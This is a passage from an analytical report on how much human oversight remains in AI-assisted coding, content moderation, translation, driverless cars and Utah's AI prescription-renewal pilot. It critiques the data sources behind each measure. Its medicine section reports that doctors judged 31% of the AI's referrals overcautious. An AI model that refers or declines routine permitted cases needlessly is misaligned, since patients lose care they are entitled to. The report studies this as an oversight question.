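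Anthropic also cites outside counts of software projects that use coding agents. A study of 128,000 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, detected agents in an estimated 16% to 23% of them at the end of October 2025. A follow-up found a rate more than twice as high among projects created after that. Both relied on traces such as a tag naming the agent as co-author, so they probably missed many cases. The counts show that agents were spreading quickly, but they don't measure whether anyone read the code.

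Sarkar found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code from an agent, a finding that Anthropic cites and that resembles its own result on auto-approval. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners in 2025 and found that agents in real use tended to be simple and supervised by people. Neither result measures how much code goes unreviewed, and developers may read code before accepting it.

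Researchers could make such a count from public records, because GitHub stores who approved a proposed change and who merged it. They would count the changes that carry an agent's tag and have no approval from a human account. The count would be too high for one-person projects, whose owners may read the code without recording a review, and too low where a colleague clicked "approve" without looking. Interviewing the owners of a few hundred randomly chosen changes would give a rough correction for both errors. Researchers couldn't study private company code, which probably matters more, unless the companies took part.

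### What moved, and who is counting

The largest changes occurred among unusual users. Anthropic's staff intervened less, and turns lengthened at the extreme end of Claude Code use. The chat series rose and fell by a few points, and the median coding turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Heavy users have more skill, more computing power and more checkable work than most people, so their habits may not spread to a law office or a hospital. They may also be a few months ahead of everyone else, in which case others will follow.

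Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the systems and has an interest in showing both human involvement and AI autonomy. A high augmentation figure supports the view that AI helps workers instead of replacing them, while reports of long unattended runs help to sell agents. Readers therefore can't correct for bias by adjusting every figure in the same direction.

In the autonomy study, Anthropic also uses the evidence to argue against regulations that require people to approve every action, which it says would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Six months later, it made auto mode the default for many customers. The advice may be right, and Anthropic's later experiment with permission prompts supports it. But the autonomy study measured how often people interrupted Claude, not whether they stopped anything harmful.

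Selective reporting seems a bigger risk than false figures. Anthropic has published results that weaken its own headline findings, including the second sorting of the August data and the warning that Claude overestimates human involvement. But it decides which questions to ask, which model does the sorting and which results appear in the main text. Privacy rules, though reasonable, prevent outsiders from reading the conversations to check the figures.

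In a recent pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of aggregate usage data. This gave the company less control over the questions, although the groups still depended on its data and analysis tool. A group with that access could request the human share of planning decisions for each month since October 2025. It could limit the sample to people who used Claude Code throughout that period and have the same model classify the decisions from every month.

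## What operating records show in moderation, translation, driving and medicine

Anthropic's logs come from one company and go back less than two years. Social networks, translation companies, makers of self-driving cars and medical regulators also keep records, and the law makes some of them public. These records count different things, from deleted posts to safety drivers taking the wheel.

### Content moderation

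The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send users an explanation, called a statement of reasons, each time they remove or restrict a post. Platforms must also file a version without personal data in a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. For each decision, the platform itself reports in separate fields whether software found the post and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

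Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed all 630 million statements that eight large social networks filed in the second half of 2025. They compared the labels in those statements with the totals in the same companies' periodic transparency reports.

| Platform | Label on its decisions | What conflicts with it |
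|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | Its own reports count 259 million removals on its own initiative, against 169 million in the database |
| Pinterest | 99% partly automated | Its own reports give very high levels of full automation |
| Facebook and Instagram | None fully automated | Their own reports describe extensive automated moderation |
| X | Almost all not automated | It acted on posts almost instantly |

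X's label is the hardest to believe, because a person can't read and judge a post almost as soon as it appears. Pinterest's label affects any overall figure the most. TikTok's fully automated decisions make up about 24% of the 630 million. Pinterest filed about as many statements as TikTok, so if it relabelled its partly automated decisions as fully automated, the fully automated share would rise by another 27 points without any change in how platforms moderate.

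Some of the confusion may come from the word "partly". Suppose a moderator bans one picture and software then removes 10,000 copies of it. The platform files 10,000 statements, all marked "partly automated", although a person made the only real judgement and looked at only one of the posts. Pinterest's records would fit this pattern, since half of the posts it acted on were more than a year old, but this is a guess about how Pinterest works.

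No sound series on the human share of moderation exists. The database now covers three years, but a chart of its labels would mostly show changes in how companies fill in a form. Two early studies, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) and *Automated Transparency* (2024), found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of full automation elsewhere but labelled none of it in the database. The mismatches remained after the Commission standardised the periodic reports in July 2025. LinkedIn reported 4 million removals on its own initiative, against 150,000 in the database, and YouTube reported 30 million, against 170,000. X filed almost nothing for the first eight weeks of the period.

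The form itself causes part of the problem. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) studied the fields for the type of violation, which platforms often fill with a catch-all category, and found that the official categories overlap and fit some services badly. It did not study the automation labels, but companies face a similar problem when they have to choose between "partly" and "fully" without a clear test.

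#### Whether the removals were right

Platforms also have to report how accurate their automated systems are. Facebook reported 100% accuracy after rounding, 96% precision and 52% recall. Precision is the share of the system's removals that were correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it found. All three figures can be true because most posts break no rules. If 100 posts in a million break the rules, and the system removes 52 of those and 2 that are allowed, it makes only 50 mistakes in a million but misses 48 of the 100 rule-breaking posts.

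YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' posts. It is unlikely to run a system that misses nearly everything it should find, so it probably calculated the figure in some other way. In any case, these figures describe the software and don't show whether decisions are better when a person takes part.

Platforms must report how many complaints they receive from users about removals and how many of those decisions they reverse. These figures don't give the error rate, because many people with a good case never complain. If users appeal 200 of 10,000 removals and the platform reverses 60, it has reversed 30% of the appealed removals and 0.6% of all removals. A platform could also lower both percentages by rejecting more appeals.

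Reversals are less useful than they could be because the public record doesn't let outsiders compare them for automated and human decisions. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined 25 real statements, one per platform. All of them recorded whether the decision was automated, but none contained enough information for a reader to tell whether it was right, and the public version omits how the user could challenge it. An auditor with access to the posts could compare the accuracy of automated and human decisions by drawing a random sample under each label and having independent moderators judge the posts again.

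### Translation

Translators were correcting machine drafts, a job called post-editing, long before ChatGPT. Researchers usually measure the amount of editing with the edit rate, known as HTER. This is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete, replace or move to turn the draft into the final text, divided by the number of words in the final text. Four such changes in a 50-word passage give an edit rate of 8%. The measure depends only on the two texts, so a translator who rewrites a sentence and then restores the draft gets a rate of zero for that sentence.

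Editing time is the other common measure. *DivEMT* (2022), which compared professional translators working into several languages, recorded it in seconds per word of the original. Time reflects some of the thinking that leaves no trace in the text. For example, a translator may spend two minutes deciding that a legal term is correct, which can be the most valuable part of the job. But *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow* (2019) found that translators differed in how long they took, and that more edits did not necessarily mean more time. *Time Is Effort* (2025) lists mental effort as something researchers study separately from both time and edits.

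The edit rate depends heavily on who is editing. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators had an average edit rate of 8.0% on machine-translated abstracts, while experts in language technology had a rate more than ten points higher. Translators may have changed less because they are trained to fix only what needs fixing. If an agency replaced these translators with the experts, its measured human share would more than double, even with the same machine output.

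#### The long series

The best-known long series of editing times comes from Translated, an Italian translation company that also sells machine translation. In 2022 it announced that its translators' average editing time had fallen from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to about 2 seconds, or from 58 minutes to 33 for a 1,000-word text. The company measures these times itself, and a decline helps it advertise its software. There seems to be no independent series of similar length, and the academic studies can't be combined into one because each used different languages, texts, systems and editors.

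Machine translation improved a great deal over those seven years, so better drafts probably explain much of the fall in editing time. But it would also fall if translators became less careful, and they have a reason to, since agencies commonly pay less per word for post-editing than for translation. It would also fall if customers began sending simpler texts, such as product listings that nobody would have paid to translate before.

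Comparing how much people edit machine and human translations can separate the first two explanations. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), editors worked on both kinds, and each text was scored on how similar it was before and after editing, with 1 meaning no change. Machine drafts scored about 0.75 on average and the human translation scored 0.90, so editors changed the human text roughly 40% as much as the machine drafts on this scale. Some editing is a matter of taste and would continue however good the machine became. The amount of editing correlated only weakly with a system's quality.

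An agency could mix a few human translations into its editors' work every year without telling them. If edits to the machine drafts fell while edits to the human translations stayed level, the machine would be improving, but if both fell together, the editors would be becoming less strict. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) used a similar blind comparison, so the method is practical, but nobody has published results from repeating it over time.

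### Driving

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements. A disengagement happens when the safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or some other concern. The companies count these themselves, and readers of the reports usually divide the miles driven by the number of disengagements.

| Year | Company | Miles per disengagement |
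|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Waymo | about 5,600 |
| 2018 | Waymo | about 11,000 |
| 2019 | Waymo | 13,219 |
| 2019 | Cruise | 12,221 |
| 2024 | Nuro | 2,044 |
| 2025 | Nuro | 646 |

The first two figures come from Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), the next two from Claims Journal (2020), and Nuro's from Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that used the state's data. Robohub calls disengagements a "messy" statistic because different teams report different things. A nervous safety driver disengages the system more often than a relaxed one, even in the same car.

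The average distance between disengagements can also depend on a small number of events. Waymo covered 1.26 million miles in 2018, according to Automotive Fleet, with about 115 disengagements. If its drivers had waited a moment longer in 30 of those cases and the car had coped, the average would have been nearly 15,000 miles. A company that moves its testing from familiar streets to difficult ones will also get a worse average, so Nuro's fall to 646 miles doesn't necessarily mean its cars got worse.

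California's Department of Motor Vehicles doesn't recommend using its autonomous vehicle testing reports to compare companies. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which announces the latest reports, notes that they are not designed for that purpose. They also leave out cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service, so they miss the driving where the human share of decisions falls most. Waymo reported 3.3 million test miles in California for the year to November 2025. By February 2026 it was driving over 4 million miles a week across the US with nobody at the wheel.

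The department plans to replace disengagement reports with other measures, including traffic violations, system failures, hard braking, cars that get stuck, and crashes. The public will learn more about safety from these, but the department's list does not include how often a person helps the car.

#### Remote assistance

When a driverless car meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request to a worker in an office, who looks at the scene and suggests what to do. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often this happens. All seven refused to give a figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that the frequency "varies". May Mobility objected that companies measure it differently, so the numbers could mislead.

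Waymo, which disclosed more than most, has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and its cars give over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or at most about 1.8 minutes per ride. An ordinary exchange lasts only seconds. If each request takes 15 seconds, the staffing figures are consistent with three or four requests per ride if workers are busy half of the time, or about one request every seven rides if they are busy 2% of the time.

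Waymo argued in its letter to the senator that the raw number of requests doesn't matter for judging its system. It wrote that requests per mile had fallen substantially, without saying by how much, and that the car resolves the "vast majority" of them before the worker answers. The car can also reject the advice. Waymo has a commercial interest in playing down human help, but it is right that a request isn't the same as a human decision.

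These counts could differ widely. In an invented example, a car sends 100 requests, resolves 80 by itself while waiting, and gets answers from workers to the other 20. It rejects 2 of the answers and follows 18, but in 10 of those 18 cases it would have done the same thing anyway. People then made 100 decisions if we count requests, 20 if we count answers, 18 if we count answers the car followed, and 8 if we count only answers that changed what the car did. Only the car's maker could calculate the last figure, by simulating what the car would have done without the workers' answers.

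Requests also differ in kind. Some of Waymo's requests are only to check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, while others are for a path around an obstacle. At May Mobility, workers can approve a manoeuvre that takes the car outside its pre-approved behaviour, which makes them a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. Tesla's remote workers can drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. A single industry-wide rate would combine all of these.

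Advice can matter a great deal even when the software makes the final choice. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Waymo's design was meant to reject unsafe suggestions but didn't reject this one. Senator Markey's office treats the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances, which seems fair, although one incident isn't enough to tell how often the software accepts bad advice.

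Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The company's figure covers the cars together with their remote workers, so it doesn't measure how safe the cars would be without that help.

### Medicine

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot meant to take doctors out of routine prescription renewals in stages. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The state waived some of its licensing rules to allow the pilot.

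The system checks the patient's identity and current prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how doctors' checks would shrink:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review of renewals |
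|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every one, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every one, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% each month, afterwards |

Doctors still read every case in phase 2, but prescriptions are issued without waiting for their review, so people are no longer in the loop from the start of that phase. Accounts of the thresholds differ. Fortune (2026) reported at launch that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each category of drug, which would mean 2,000 checks across eight categories instead of 250.

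A more serious gap is that the agreement sets no pass mark for the measures Doctronic must report, including how often doctors agree with the AI. The state added pass marks in its second pilot, with Legion, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests before their checks can take place after renewal, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000 before they can check only a sample.

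#### The first results

Utah published five months of Doctronic's results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. Out of every 100 requests, doctors therefore wanted more information on six or seven that the AI would have renewed, and would have renewed eight or nine that it referred to them.

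Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of Legion's pass mark. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. That figure would also miss Legion's mark, even though this method can only raise the score, since no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved.

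Utah's AI office makes a better argument in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, which notes that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If two competent doctors differ in 9% of cases, no system could reach 98% agreement with both. A system may therefore meet a pass mark for agreement because its reviewers are lenient.

Another weakness of agreement as a safety test is that the doctors judged the renewals on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor would see a file that looked complete and approve it, and the records would count this as agreement. The doctors also worked for Doctronic. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argues that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use. The state could test the reviewers as well as the AI by planting some unsafe renewals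 among the real ones.

The samples are also too small to reveal rare harms. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously injure a patient, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 renewals would include no such case, and a 29% chance that the 1,250 in the first two phases would include none. Legion's 98% threshold allows four disagreements in 250, so a system that barely passed could have a true disagreement rate of 4%.

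According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state by about three months into the pilot. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the disagreements between doctors and the AI as no more than minor to moderate risks. The state acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most measures of outcomes to later phases.

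#### Pressure to move on

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in an April letter that each refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor still approved every renewal. This was a reasonable defence of phase 1, but the board was mainly worried about what comes after it.

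*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so the state had apparently not rushed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients the system refers unnecessarily, but results from the old settings would no longer describe the new ones, so someone would have to show again that the agreement rate had held.

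Even in phase 3, doctors would see about 32 to 35 of every 100 requests if the system still referred 28% of them and doctors checked 5% to 10% of the renewals it issued. Most of the human share would then depend on how readily the AI refers a case, which the company controls.

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers four pilots, with two large health systems signed on. The state asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

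### Where people stepped back, and on what grounds

| Field | Did the human share fall? | Outcomes measured at the same time? | Main reason for less review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Unknown, because platforms label decisions inconsistently | Platforms' own accuracy figures | Volume |
| Translation | Editing time fell at one company | Not in the same series | Cost and speed |
| Driving | Yes, safety drivers left many cars, but nobody publishes the amount of remote help | Crashes and injuries | Commercial service, under state permits |
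| Prescription renewals in Utah | Not yet | Agreement and incidents, with health outcomes to follow | Access and cost, with evidence as a condition |

Volume alone would make it hard for people to decide every moderation case. The eight networks filed about 3.4 million statements a day. At 30 seconds each, human review would take about 3,600 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. The largest companies could afford that, so they have chosen speed and economy over review. None of the public records show that they first tested how many wrong removals would result.

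In translation, the customer usually decides how much human editing to buy. A company that wants a manual for a medical device can pay for a full edit, and one that wants 50,000 product descriptions can skip it. This may be sensible, but it makes the number of mistakes that reach readers harder to document than the falling cost of translation.

Of the four fields, driving has the best data on outcomes and the worst data on how many decisions humans make. Waymo could collect its 127 million driverless miles only after it removed the drivers, so the crash record supports keeping them out but can't have been the reason for removing them. Its earlier evidence came from tests with a person ready to take over. Utah has the same problem, because even a large number of renewals approved in advance by a doctor can't show what happens when nobody approves them.

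The Swedish mammography trial dealt with this by randomly assigning women to the old or new arrangement. Utah could do the same in its second phase by having doctors approve a random half of the renewals in advance, then comparing the two groups' hospital visits and side effects over the next few months. With 1,000 patients, the comparison would detect only large differences. Pooling data from the state's pilots would help if the companies agreed to count the same outcomes.
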